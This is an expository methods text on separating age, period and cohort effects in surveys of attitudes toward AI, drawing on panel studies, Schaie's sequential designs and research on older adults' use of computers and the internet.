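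Bijlsma and colleagues expect that most real studies will lack a complete set of paths for even one of the three variables. An incomplete set can still supply a bound if the researcher knows whether the missing paths raise or lower the estimate. In their review, Fosse and Winship did this with the vocabulary scores of 23,824 white American men aged 30 and older. If vocabulary does not decline with age on average, the cohort slope must be at least 0.51 in the model's units. They then measured the path through education, which gave a cohort slope of 0.89. Later cohorts had also watched more television and read fewer newspapers, which probably hurt their vocabulary, so Fosse and Winship treated 0.89 as an upper limit.

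The same approach could work for attitudes toward AI. If the measured paths gave an age slope of 0.05, and there were good reasons to think that the unmeasured paths made people more concerned as they aged, 0.05 would be a lower limit on the age slope. Together with an upper limit of 0.5, it would put the cohort slope between −0.2 and 0.25. That would rule out a large decline in concern from one generation to the next, but people born later could still be more or less concerned than people born earlier.

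## Following the same people over time

Some young Americans must have grown more concerned about AI between 2024 and 2026, because newcomers to the age group cannot account for the whole rise in the Pew figures. But the published percentages do not show who became more concerned, how many became less concerned, or whether these changes lasted. A panel can show all of this because it records the same people's answers over time.

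The best example on AI so far is a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers 1,330 American adults who answered in February and March 2026 and 1,320 who answered in June and July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times. The respondents belong to a *probability-based* panel, meaning that researchers invite randomly chosen people instead of letting volunteers sign up.

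Opposition to building new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% in those four months. Comparing the two full samples gives a rise of 11.8 points, with a 95% interval from 6.9 to 16.6. Averaging each person's change gives 12.5 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1. None of the second figure can come from turnover in the sample, because it compares the same people at both times. Its interval is also narrower because stable differences between people cancel out. With a fresh sample each time, the center would have needed nearly twice as many respondents for the same precision.

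With panels, researchers can also see changes in individual answers that don't show up in averages. The share of adults who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, and the center's summary, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), describes broader views of AI as stable. Yet the correlation between people's first and second answers to this question was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some people may have reconsidered, while others may have been unsure both times whether to pick "somewhat negative" or the middle option.

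### What change within a person contains

A person's birth year never changes, so a constant cohort effect cancels out when researchers subtract someone's earlier answer from their later one. The age and period trends remain. For each year between waves:

**change within a person = *α* + *π***

In the Pew series, this sum is 3.25 points a year under both the ageing and cohort explanations, so a panel study could not show which is correct, no matter how many people it followed or how often it surveyed them. A researcher who models each person's changes using age but not survey year will get an "age effect" of 3.25 points a year, though most or all of it may be due to events.

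Over a few months, almost all of the change in people's attitudes is a period effect. Ageing could have added at most 0.6 points to opposition between Annenberg's two surveys, even at the steepest steady age slope that a percentage scale allows, about 1.67 points a year. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points among adults under 30, 8 points among those aged 30 to 49, 13 points among those aged 50 to 64 and 16 points among those 65 and older, so something other than ageing caused the shift. A panel long enough to show ageing, such as one lasting 20 years, loses this advantage because the effects of events also accumulate over that time.

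### Testing whether changes last

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test of whether people who change an answer keep the new one. They compared two models of how someone answers the same question again and again:

- **Active updating:** answer now = previous answer + new influences
- **Settled dispositions:** answer now = personal baseline + temporary influences

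In the first model, a change persists because each answer becomes the starting point for the next. In the second, people drift from their baseline and then return to it.

Two waves cannot separate the models, since both allow the second answer to differ from the first. Suppose a woman rates her worry about AI at 2 out of 10 in the first wave and 6 in the second. If she has updated her view, the best guess for the third wave is 6. If her view is settled, her two answers are equally good clues to her baseline, and the best guess is 4. Her third answer alone would prove little, but the pattern across many people is informative. Kiley and Vaisey estimate it with this equation:

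**expected third answer = constant + *β* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]**

The weight on the more recent answer is *φ*, which is 0.5 if views are settled and approaches 1 if people update. The number *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and is 0 if people answer at random. With a constant of 0 and a *β* of 1, the woman's expected third answer is 4 when *φ* is 0.5, 4.4 when it is 0.6 and 6 when it is 1.

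Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed several groups of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second waves. If those changes were temporary, about half, or 129 people, should have repeated their new answer in the third wave, but 147 did. The extra 18 people are less than 1% of the sample, even though this question's *φ* of 0.62 was higher than that of three-quarters of the questions.

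About 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating, and lasting changes involved no more than 5% of people on any question. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, then compared the models using all three answers instead of only predicting the last. Analysing each group of respondents separately gave them 536 datasets. The settled model fitted better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%, with the rest unclear. The updating model fitted better in every group for only three questions, all about behaviours (reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars).

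These results are consistent with events changing opinion. Suppose ChatGPT's release had permanently added one point to everybody's worry between the first and second waves. People would have kept their positions relative to one another, the constant in the equation would have absorbed the shift, and *φ* would still be 0.5. To detect such a shift, an analyst has to look at the averages as well. Careless or mistaken answers also push *φ* toward 0.5, because they look like temporary changes.

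The opposite error can occur when the thing people are judging changes. For confidence in the leaders of the federal executive branch, *φ* was 0.95 in the group interviewed from 2008 to 2012, which had a new president take office between its first two waves, and 0.57 in the group interviewed from 2010 to 2014, under one president. The first group had a new administration to judge and may not have changed its standards. A major AI release between waves could have the same effect.

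### What each pattern would mean for cohorts

If adults' views of AI are settled, differences between cohorts will last and national opinion will change mainly as younger cohorts replace older ones. The jump in young Americans' concern since 2024 would tend to fade as people returned to their baselines, unless whatever caused it continued. If people instead revise their views throughout life, the jump could last for years, but later events could just as easily erase it, so the age gap in 2026 would be a poor predictor of the gap in 2060.

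A new and lasting cohort effect requires people to update their attitudes while they are young and then settle. In that case, young adults' experiences of AI in the mid-2020s could set them apart for life, while the same events had only a passing effect on their parents.

In Kiley and Vaisey's results, American opinion on gay marriage and on legalising marijuana moved in the same direction, but through different processes. Many people changed their minds about gay marriage, and their new answers tended to last. On marijuana, they found only weak updating, and they attribute the shift mainly to cohort replacement. The direction and size of a national trend are therefore not enough to identify which process produced it.

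### Whether attitudes form mainly in youth

In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) tested two hypotheses about when people are open to changing their attitudes. Under the *impressionable years* hypothesis, people are highly open in late adolescence and early adulthood, then their openness drops sharply and stays low. Under the *increasing persistence* hypothesis, openness declines gradually throughout life. Using American election panels from 1956 to 1980, they found support for the impressionable years hypothesis.

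Young people might change more simply because more happens to them, as they leave home, start work and meet new people. *Opening "Openness to Change"* addresses this by studying Watergate, which young and old people were equally exposed to. The young still responded more, which supports the hypothesis that they are more open to change. ChatGPT would be a less clean test, because young adults use chatbots far more than older people do.

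The pattern is far from universal. Of the 108 questions on which Kiley and Vaisey found any updating, 86 showed no consistent difference by age. On 14 others, people aged 30 and under updated more. For political ideology and trust in other people, there was evidence of lasting change only up to age 30. On the remaining eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more, perhaps because younger people had not yet had to think about the matter.

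This evidence may not fully apply to AI. Most of these questions concern subjects that people grow up hearing about, such as race, religion and the role of women, and many views may settle before age 18, when the General Social Survey starts interviewing people. Nobody older than 22 in November 2026 had ChatGPT before turning 18. Older adults may have a settled outlook on technology in general, but they cannot have formed a view of chatbots in childhood.

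Four-year panels may also miss much of the change in people's attitudes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, while longer ones have found that attitudes change after major life transitions. It uses six long-running panels to develop a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change. Few respondents will have a first child or retire within four years, so even large changes then would barely affect the overall results. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the disagreement to researchers asking whether adults change instead of how much. The amount matters more for forecasting attitudes toward AI, because a cohort that started two points away from its elders will stay distinctive even if nearly all its members shift by a tenth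 of a point.

### What panels on AI have found

The test requires three waves, and Annenberg's panel has two so far. If views of AI's impact on the country are settled, answers from the first and third waves should correlate at about 0.64, as those from the first and second did. If people update at a steady rate and answer without error, the correlation should fall to 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41. A figure in between would suggest a mixture of the two.

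The center published figures by age group for each wave but did not average individual changes by age. The share expecting a negative impact fell from 53% to 47% among adults under 30 and rose from 36% to 40% among those aged 50 to 64. With only a little over 200 people in the younger group and 300 in the older, both changes could be due to chance.

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed an American panel six times, at two-month intervals, from September 2024 to July 2025. Its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* covers use of generative AI, attitudes toward it and knowledge of it. By January 2026 the institute had finished collecting the data but was still analysing them. With six waves, researchers can see whether a change between two surveys lasts through the next three or four,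 which would be a stronger test than three waves allow. But the study lasted only ten months, too short a time for ageing to have much effect.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) follows up a five-week experiment from summer 2024. Eighty-nine adults used an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, mostly to talk about feelings and personal problems, while 60 others carried on as usual. A year later, 114 of the 149 answered again. The groups no longer differed reliably, so Suh and colleagues combined them.

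| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

People reported more dependence on AI while both their enthusiasm and their objections weakened. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, and a question like that could miss such a change entirely. Dependence rose on average, but it rose for only 41% of participants over the 14 months. Suh and colleagues caution that AI changed a great deal during the study, and that they cannot separate those changes from changes in the people using it.

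The study has three waves, but they are badly spaced for Kiley and Vaisey's test because the first two were only weeks apart. People's motivation to use AI in August 2025 correlated almost equally with their motivation in June 2024 (0.73) and August 2024 (0.75). Equal correlations normally suggest settled views, but here the updating model predicts nearly the same result because there was little time for lasting change between the first two waves.

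It offers little information on age either. Older participants reported more trouble controlling their use of AI, but Suh and colleagues measured this only once, in 2025. Although the study is a panel, this comparison is cross-sectional and so depends on *α* − *γ*, like any other cross-sectional comparison. Only three of the 114 participants were under 26, and only four were over 65.

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest and smallest of these panels, which followed Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025, starting with 17 people aged 19 to 34. Each year the painters rated how positive they were about using generative AI in creative work, from 0 to 10. The average fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, then rose to 5.1 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024, before slipping to 7.6 in 2025. During the two-year rise, their worry that AI would make artworks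 all look alike dropped from 7.4 to 2.6. They still wanted copyright clarified, rating the need at 9.6 in 2024.

Aging two years cannot plausibly explain a rise of almost seven points on an 11-point scale. In interviews, painters described pressure from peers who had already adopted the tools. The painters were born in roughly the same years as the young Americans whose concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, but their attitudes moved in the opposite direction. Seventeen painters cannot represent a generation, but their case shows that people born in the same year can have very different experiences with AI.

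### Dropout and repeated questioning

Four of the 17 painters had left the study by the last two years. Even if all four had scored 0 in 2024, the average for the original group would still have been about 6.2, so their leaving does not explain the rise. Dropout can more easily explain smaller shifts. If 40 of 100 people oppose AI and ten of those opponents quit the study, opposition falls to 33% even though nobody has changed their mind.

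Dropout may have skewed the results of a study of museum professionals. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports that its panel shrank from 23 people in 2023 to 19 in 2026. Both collection researchers left before the 2025 wave, and one of them had been among the strongest opponents of AI. According to the paper, the weaker resistance in later interviews therefore shouldn't be read as a simple softening of attitudes.

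Comparing only people who answered every wave removes this error, but those who left may have changed differently from those who stayed. In Annenberg's panel, only 7% left. Even if all of them had switched from opposing local data centers to not opposing them, opposition across the original sample would still have risen by about 5 points, ignoring the survey weights. The Tübingen study lost far more people, shrinking from 1,007 to 434, partly because IWM invited to the sixth wave only those who had completed the previous five. If concern had risen by 20 points among those who stayed, a fall of about 15 points among those who left would have cancelled it.

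Dropout matters especially for comparisons by age when younger and older people leave at different rates. People who completed Suh and colleagues' follow-up were less impulsive and considerably older than those who dropped out. At the start, 47% of those who completed it reported a mental health condition, compared with 74% of those who dropped out. Weighting can restore the right mix of ages, but researchers still won't know how the missing young people's views developed.

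Answering questions about AI may change what people think of it, an effect known as *panel conditioning*. Someone who fills in six questionnaires in ten months may try a chatbot out of curiosity or start paying attention to the news. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* notes that yearly interviews may also encourage people to present a coherent story of personal growth. Other participants may repeat their old answers to seem consistent. Kiley and Vaisey explain that changes prompted by the survey make people look more like updaters, while repeating old answers makes them look more settled than they are.

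Researchers can measure conditioning by asking newcomers the same questions on the same date. If experienced panel members and newcomers of the same age and background answer differently, repeated questioning is a likely cause, although dropout could also explain the difference. Annenberg's second survey included only 79 people who had not answered the first, too few for a useful comparison.

### The unlinked answers of Pew's panel

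Other probability-based panels already contain answers about AI from several dates. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, draws on surveys from April, August and November 2025, but presents them as national trends rather than changes within individuals. Pew's standing panel has the longest series.

No published study appears to have linked the same Pew members' answers about AI across years. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) comes closest, but it compares whole-sample averages for nine AI questions across four surveys from 2021 to 2024. Its average for the concern question is 2.27 in both 2021 and 2024, although the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% to 51%. This is probably because the data file gives "equally concerned and excited"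 the highest number and "more concerned" the middle one, so moves into "more concerned" from the other two answers shift the average in opposite directions and cancel out.

Linking people's answers across Pew Research Center's August 2023 and June 2026 surveys looks feasible. Pew invited every active panel member to the 2023 survey, so anyone in the 2026 sample who had joined by then should have received that invitation too. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents, though some of them will have joined since August 2023. Only about 42% of the 30,859 people who had ever joined the panel were still active in 2023. Pew puts the 2026 survey's overall response rate at 3%, after accounting for everyone who declined to join, left or did not answer.

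Linking each person's answers across surveys would show whether the young adults who were more concerned in 2026 had been excited in 2024 or had already had mixed feelings. For people who also answered in 2023, researchers could check whether those who changed their minds between 2023 and 2024 still held their new views in 2026, and whether this was more common among the young than the old.

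## Following several birth cohorts at once

A panel that follows one cohort measures *α* + *π*, the combined yearly effect of ageing and events, while a survey at one date measures *α* − *γ*. Early research on adult intelligence showed how much the two can differ. In 1956 K. Warner Schaie tested the mental abilities of adults aged 22 to 70. Seven years later he retested as many of them as he could find and also tested a new random sample. Schaie and Willis (2010) recount in *The Seattle Longitudinal Study of Adult Cognitive Development* that the second cross-section gave essentially the same results as the first, but the retests implied different peak ages and rates of decline. Schaie delayed publication until he had a model that could explain the discrepancy.

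The Seattle study continued at seven-year intervals, adding new samples from members of a large health plan. *What Can We Learn From Longitudinal Studies of Adult Development?* (Schaie, 2005) compared the two kinds of age curve for six abilities. In the table, "SD" means standard deviation, and the last column compares people born about 70 years apart.

| Ability | Age at which scores are significantly lower in cross-sections | Age of first reliable decline in the same people | Later-born minus earlier-born |
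|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive reasoning | 46 | 67 | about +1 SD |
| Perceptual speed | 46 | 60 | about +1 SD |
| Spatial orientation | 46 | 67 | +0.6 SD |
| Verbal memory | 39 | 67 | +0.7 SD |
| Number skill | little difference by age | 60 | slightly negative |
| Verbal ability | little difference by age | 81 | mixed, with recent declines |

On the first four abilities, the oldest group in the cross-sections scored about two standard deviations below the youngest. But when the same people were followed over time, their reasoning did not reliably decline until 67, about 21 years later than the cross-sections suggested. Schaie's explanation is that people born later reasoned better at every age, which made older people look as if they had declined. For number skill, the cross-sections understated the decline. Scores hardly differed between age groups, but individuals lost the skill early and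 steeply. Schaie attributes the similar scores to older cohorts having started out better at arithmetic. The contrast for reasoning has become a textbook example, and Macmillan's *Stability or Change?* prints it for psychology students.

### Schaie's three plans

In 1965 Schaie proposed three plans for combining the basic comparisons. The table shows the smallest possible version of each, using children as the example. The last column gives the yearly trends each plan measures.

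| Plan | Who takes part, and when | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sequential | Ages 9 and 12, in both 2026 and 2029 | *α* − *γ* and *π* + *γ* |
| Cross-sequential | Children born in 2014 and 2017, in both 2026 and 2029 | *α* − *γ* and *α* + *π* |
| Cohort-sequential | Children born in 2014 and 2017, each at ages 12 and 15 | *α* + *π* and *π* + *γ* |

Comparing people of the same age at different dates gives the sum *π* + *γ*. Researchers have used the time-sequential plan to study attitudes toward computers, among other things. Schaie (2010), in *Adult Cognitive Development from a Lifespan Developmental Perspective*, notes that developmental scientists often find the cohort-sequential plan the most interesting, because it shows whether successive cohorts change in the same way over the same ages. That plan needs at least three dates, while the other two plans need only two. Schaie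 called the combination of those two the "most efficient design".

He also hoped that these plans would separate age, period and cohort effects. The psychologist Paul Baltes raised the identification problem as an objection in 1968, arguing that a study can have only two independent dimensions. The three measurable trends have the same limitation:

**(*α* − *γ*) + (*π* + *γ*) = *α* + *π***

Any two of age, period and cohort determine the third, so combining the plans adds no equation that would isolate *α*, *π* or *γ*. Schaie had expected the effect left out of each plan to appear as an interaction between the other two. Masche and van Dulmen (2004), in *Advances in disentangling age, cohort, and time effects*, report that Adam (1978) traced this expectation to a sign error and proved that Schaie's rules for deciding between the effects were wrong. By 1975 Schaie and Baltes had agreed that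 age and cohort are enough to describe the data, but they still thought that distinguishing all three effects could help explain the data.

Masche and van Dulmen recommend starting with the simplest explanation, but their own example shows that this can miss an age effect. They analysed interviews with 6,105 Germans aged 13 to 29, from separate samples in 1991 and 1996. Older respondents gave their parents more advice and practical help than younger ones did, and respondents in 1996 gave less than people of the same age had in 1991. Within each cohort, help had not changed. A cohort effect alone could explain these results, if people born later help their parents less. The results would also fit if people help more as they get older but events reduced help at every age. After adding measures of possible causes, such as whether respondents had left home, Masche and van Dulmen concluded that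 help generally did increase with age.

### Joining short panels into one curve

Following a single cohort through childhood takes most of two decades, and many families drop out. Britain's Millennium Cohort Study began with about 19,000 children born in 2000 and 2001, and 61% remained at age 14, according to *Theoretical Sampling Design Options for a New Birth Cohort* (Shlomo, Skinner and Kim, 2019). An *accelerated longitudinal design*, which the psychologist Richard Bell introduced in 1953, saves time by following several cohorts of different ages for a few years each. Researchers then combine the data into one long age curve. *Autism through midlife* (2023), for example, used 22 years of data on people who were 10 to 52 at the start to estimate about 60 years of change.

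A study of children's views of AI could start with groups aged 6, 9 and 12 in 2026 and question them again in 2029 and 2032. It would then cover ages 6 to 18 in six years. The grid below gives the birth year of the children observed at each age and date, and bold type marks the ages at which the study observes more than one cohort.

| Age | 2026 | 2029 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2020 | | |
| 9 | **2017** | **2020** | |
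| 12 | **2014** | **2017** | **2020** |
| 15 | | **2014** | **2017** |
| 18 | | | 2014 |

The existing studies of children and robots contain no such overlaps, because researchers questioned the children in each study only once. NCRM, a British centre for research methods, presents the overlaps as an improvement on a cross-section because researchers can use them to test whether the cohorts are equivalent. Researchers usually check whether different cohorts give the same average answer at the same age. If they do, Shlomo and colleagues explain, researchers can report one common curve, and if they don't, each cohort may need its own.

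The 12-year-olds of 2029 were born three years later than those of 2026 and also answer three years later, so:

**difference between neighbouring cohorts at the same age = 3(*π* + *γ*)**

The check tests whether the period and cohort trends add up to zero. Shlomo and colleagues write that the overlaps let researchers analyse cohort effects separately from age effects, but this is true only if there is no period effect.

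It may be reasonable to expect *π* + *γ* to be close to zero over six years for height or reading, but not for attitudes toward AI. Among American adults, the sum averaged about 3 points a year between 2021 and 2026, so neighbouring cohorts in a panel like this one would have differed by 9 points at the same age. Nobody has comparable figures for children, but they live through the same changes in technology.

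Passing the check would not prove much either. Suppose growing up lowers children's ratings of how much a robot can feel by 0.2 points a year on the earlier 0-to-3 scale. Ratings also drop by 0.1 points a year at every age as the novelty wears off, while each later birth year starts out 0.1 points higher. At any given age, the period and cohort trends cancel, so the short panels join perfectly. But the joined curve falls by 0.3 points a year, 1.5 times the true age effect.

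Small samples can also hide a failure. If answers vary as much as they did in Reinecke's first experiment, a comparison of two groups of 50 children would miss a true gap of 0.3 points about four times in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 300 children per group. The check must compare the cohorts' levels as well as their slopes. *Autism through midlife* tested whether slopes differed with people's age at the start, but that test would miss a steady cohort trend, because the slope within every cohort is *α* + *π*.

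### When the cohorts do not line up

Suppose instead that the 12-year-olds' average rating is 1.2 in 2026, 1.5 in 2029 and 1.8 in 2032, so *π* + *γ* is 0.1 points a year. Within each survey, ratings are 0.2 points lower for each additional year of age, as in the earlier example. The average rating of the children born in 2020 then falls from 2.4 at age 6 to 2.1 at age 9 and 1.8 at age 12.

If the researchers ignored the failed check and averaged all the children of each age, the curve would fall from 2.4 at age 6 to 0.6 at age 18, or 0.15 points a year. Ratings within every cohort fall by only 0.1 points a year. A child who started at 2.4 and declined at that rate would have a rating of 1.2 at age 18, twice what the curve predicts.

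The separate paths still show how quickly the children in each cohort are changing and how much the average 12-year-old's view has shifted, which may be all a teacher or toy designer needs to know. Assumptions about direction also put bounds on the effects. If events are not lowering ratings and later cohorts do not start lower than earlier ones, *π* and *γ* must each lie between 0 and 0.1, and the age slope must lie between −0.2 and −0.1. Under these assumptions, growing up makes children more sceptical, even though the exact contribution of events is unknown.

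The schedule also lets researchers compare some pairs of cohorts twice, such as children born in 2014 and 2017 at ages 12 and 15. If the 2017 cohort rates robots 0.6 points higher at 12 but only 0.3 points higher at 15, something other than a lasting cohort difference must have changed, because a lasting difference would contribute equally to both gaps. Events may have raised ratings by 0.3 points more between 2026 and 2029 than between 2029 and 2032. If so, the gap between children born in 2017 and 2020 should shrink by the same amount from age 9 to age 12. If it does not, the difference between the two older cohorts may have faded as they grew up, or events may have affected some ages more than others.

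The curve is weaker at its two ends because each relies on a single cohort, with only children born in 2020 answering at age 6 and only those born in 2014 answering at 18. The older group was about eight when ChatGPT came out and the younger group about two. Shlomo and colleagues warn that when society is changing, researchers may not be able to predict what a young cohort will be like in its teens by "borrowing" from an older one.

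### Fresh samples at each date

Children born in 2020 will be answering for the third time at age 12 in 2032, while the 12-year-olds of 2026 were answering for the first time. A difference between the two groups may come partly from repeated questioning or from dropout. Schaie drew his new sample in 1963 partly to measure the effect of retesting, and a later challenge to his conclusions relied on the same kind of sample.

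Salthouse (2014), in *Aging Cognition Unconfounded by Prior Test Experience*, compared people from the same birth years who had each taken the tests only once. In the Seattle data, for instance, he compared 25-year-olds tested in 1984 with different people who were 32 in 1991 and others who were 39 in 1998. He made similar comparisons in a Swedish project and in his own study in Virginia. In all three, the trends within cohorts closely resembled the cross-sectional ones. Scores on most abilities declined from fairly early in adulthood, although vocabulary held up better. In Virginia, adults under about 60 often scored higher when retested about three years later, which Salthouse attributes to practice with the tests.

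If trends within cohorts match the cross-sections, *π* + *γ* must be close to zero, meaning that people of a given age scored about the same in each survey. But Schaie reports that between 1970 and 1998, scores in Seattle rose overall on every ability he tracked except number skill. Both findings could be right if most of the gains came before 1984, the first year of the scores Salthouse used. However, Salthouse also argues that figures Schaie and colleagues published in 1973 support his own interpretation.

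Practice probably accounts for part of the gap between Schaie's two sets of curves, but it cannot explain the gap in number skill. Practice raises the scores of people who return for retesting, yet their number skill declined much more than the cross-sections suggested. Number skill is therefore the safer example of how a single survey can mislead, though reasoning is better known.

For the study of children, researchers could recruit new groups aged 6, 9, 12 and 15 in 2029. The gap between the new and returning 9-year-olds would show roughly how much repeated questioning and dropout had shifted the answers. Comparing the new 9-year-olds with those of 2026, who were also answering for the first time, would give a cleaner estimate of *π* + *γ*. The new 6-year-olds, born in 2023, would be among the first children born after ChatGPT's release. Comparing them with the 6-year-olds of 2026 would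 show how far views at that age had shifted.

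## What happened with computers, the internet and online voting

Computers and the internet have a longer record than AI chatbots. Older people also lagged behind younger ones in the 1990s, and researchers have since watched both groups age. In *Age and cohort effects in gerontechnology*, Fozard and Wahl (2012) argued that specialists in technology for older people usually attributed such gaps to ageing, often mistakenly, because younger and older people had learned about the internet in different circumstances. Going through school and work without computers is particular to some generations, unlike weakening eyesight, which comes with age in all of them.

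### Comfort with computers

Between 1994 and 2013, American researchers asked 3,917 adults aged 18 to 98 about their attitudes toward computers. Older adults felt less comfortable with computers than younger adults, and less confident that they could use them. People born more recently had more positive attitudes, as did people with more education or more experience with computers. Men were more positive than women, but the difference was smaller at older ages.

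The researchers used Schaie's time-sequential design, which includes comparing people of the same age at different dates (*π* + *γ*). Treating the difference between them as an effect of birth year assumes that *π* is zero, meaning that nothing between 1994 and 2013 steadily made people of all ages more comfortable with computers. This is hard to believe, because the web, home broadband and smartphones all spread in those years.

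Suppose, for illustration, that comfort with computers, on a 100-point scale, was 0.4 points lower for each year of age within a survey, and rose by 0.3 points a year among people of any given age. If events had no effect, people were 0.3 points more comfortable for each year later they were born, and ageing lowered comfort by 0.1 points a year. If birth year had no effect, ageing lowered comfort by 0.4 points a year. Birth year could explain the whole age gap only if events had made people less comfortable, so ageing probably had some effect. But if comfort was 0.3 points lower for each year of age and rose by 0.4 points a year, ageing might have made people more comfortable. An age gap that persists for 20 years is therefore not enough to show that ageing causes it.

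### Internet use in England

The English Longitudinal Study of Ageing has interviewed people aged 50 and older roughly every two years since 2002. In *Internet use and the digital divide*, Gilleard and Higgs (2008) used it to argue that the gap in internet use lay mainly between people born before and after the Second World War, because the gap remained after they adjusted for income, education, employment and health. But some part of ageing that the survey did not measure could also explain the remaining gap.

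Matthews, Nazroo and Marshall (2018), in *Digital inclusion in later life*, followed people in the same study through six waves, from 2002 to 2012, and estimated the change in frequent internet use within each cohort. It rose fastest in the younger cohorts, while in the older cohorts it rose at first and then fell. According to the charity Age UK (2016), this rise and fall occurred among people who were 75 or older when first interviewed.

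Each cohort's path measures *α* + *π*, so a rise could come from ageing, events or both. The fall is more informative because events probably did not drive people away from the internet. More services were moving online during that decade, and younger cohorts were still starting to use the internet. If *π* was zero or positive, a falling path means that *α* was negative. Matthews and colleagues also found that poor health was a key influence on the paths, which fits an age effect. The main alternative explanation is that the internet changed in ways that put off only the very old.

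Few older people had stopped using the internet. Age UK cites official figures showing that 4.8% of people aged 75 and older, and 4.3% of those aged 65 to 74, had used the internet before but not in the last three months. Fewer of the older group had ever gone online, so a larger share of those who had were lapsed users. Still, lapses on this scale cannot account for most of the gap in internet use between old and young.

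Knowles, Steptoe and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Differences in Internet Use Amongst Older Adults*, analysed a later wave of the English study, with 6,373 participants, most interviewed in 2022. Despite the title, the three "cohorts" are age bands in a single cross-section. The table adds each band's approximate birth years and its age in 1995, when the web was starting to reach the public. Regular users are those who went online at least monthly.

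| Age in 2022 | Born | Age in 1995 | Regular users | Never online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–64 | 1958–1972 | 23–37 | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| 65–79 | 1943–1957 | 38–52 | 91.1% | 7.5% |
| 80 and older | 1942 or earlier | 53 or older | 65.7% | 32.3% |

Internet use drops sharply among people over 80. They are the frailest group, but also the most likely to have finished their careers without needing the internet.

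Knowles and colleagues tested eight possible explanations for the age gap. Poor cognitive ability, less education and not having paid work each accounted for between 5.5% and 7.8% of it. Sex, wealth, marital status, mobility problems and long-term illness explained less. All eight together accounted for 16.3%. Poor sight and hearing, stiff hands, depression and loneliness were also linked to lower use, but explained little of its decline with age.

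The three factors that mattered most reflect a mix of age and cohort effects. People stop working as they get older, but having few years of schooling mostly reflects when someone was born. Cognitive ability reflects both, as the Seattle study showed.

That leaves about 84% of the gap unexplained. Knowles and colleagues speculate that it may be a cohort effect, which depends on how old people were when the internet arrived and whether their friends took it up. But they divided education into only two levels and compared the lowest quarter on cognitive ability with everyone else, so finer measures of the same factors might explain more. AlphaGalileo's *New findings shed new light on ageing and the 'digital divide'*, a 2026 press release about the paper, describes internet use as "less driven by a person's age" than by cognitive ability, education and employment. This goes much further than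 the evidence, because those factors explain only a small part of the age gap and two of them change with age.

Health mattered more in the six-wave study than in this one. Both results could be right if poor health makes some people stop using the internet, but most people who are offline at 80 never used it.

### Going online after 40

Older cohorts also went online, although internet use differed between cohorts. *Towards bridging the grey digital divide* (Huxhold, Hees and Webster, 2020) compared two cross-sections of the German Ageing Survey, totaling 7,004 people aged 40 to 85. The share with internet access at home or work rose from 29% in 2002 to 74% in 2014.

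Turnover alone cannot explain that rise. The survey covers 46 birth years, and 12 of them changed between the two dates. Suppose that nobody in the departing cohorts had access and everybody in the arriving ones did. If all birth years were the same size, turnover would have contributed:

**12/46 × 100 ≈ 26 points**

The total rise was 45 points. The cohorts that turned 40 by 2014, born from 1963 to 1974, were larger than average, which would raise the figure of 26 somewhat. Even so, many people who were already over 40 in 2002 must have gained access by 2014.

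Whether the age gap narrowed depends on the measure. Huxhold and colleagues report that the share with access grew by a larger factor in the two older groups than among people aged 40 to 54, and count this as support for their prediction that the gap would shrink. But a group that starts low can easily grow by a larger factor. The odds of having access (the share with access divided by the share without) rose about sevenfold in the whole sample. A sevenfold rise in the odds would take one group from 50% to 88% and another from 10% to 44%. The lower group's share would more than quadruple, but the gap would widen from 40 to 44 percentage points. On the odds scale, Huxhold and colleagues found no significant change in the age gap.

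Huxhold and colleagues did find that one likely cause of the gap had weakened. In 2002, people who scored one standard deviation above average on a test of mental speed had 1.91 times the odds of having internet access, after adjusting for sex, education and income. By 2014 the figure was 1.27. They suggest this is because the internet had become easier to use. If so, the age effect depends on the technology, because slower thinking matters less when a technology is easy to use.

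Huxhold and colleagues did not try to divide the age gap into age and cohort effects. They wrote that information about people's internet experience at work before retirement would have helped, but the survey had not collected it.

### Technology generations

The theory of *technology generations* applies Mannheim's idea of early impressions to technology. It holds that the machines people get used to when they are young shape how they deal with later ones, and it specifies which birth cohorts should differ. Sackmann and Winkler (2013), in *Technology generations revisited*, started with four generations, which grew up respectively with mechanical technology, the revolution in household appliances, the wider spread of technology, and computers. They then asked whether a fifth, the internet generation, had emerged.

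Using official German data from 2004 and 2009, Sackmann and Winkler found that the generations still differed in private internet use in 2009. The internet generation also differed significantly from the computer generation in what technology people had and how they used it. They concluded that a new generation had emerged.

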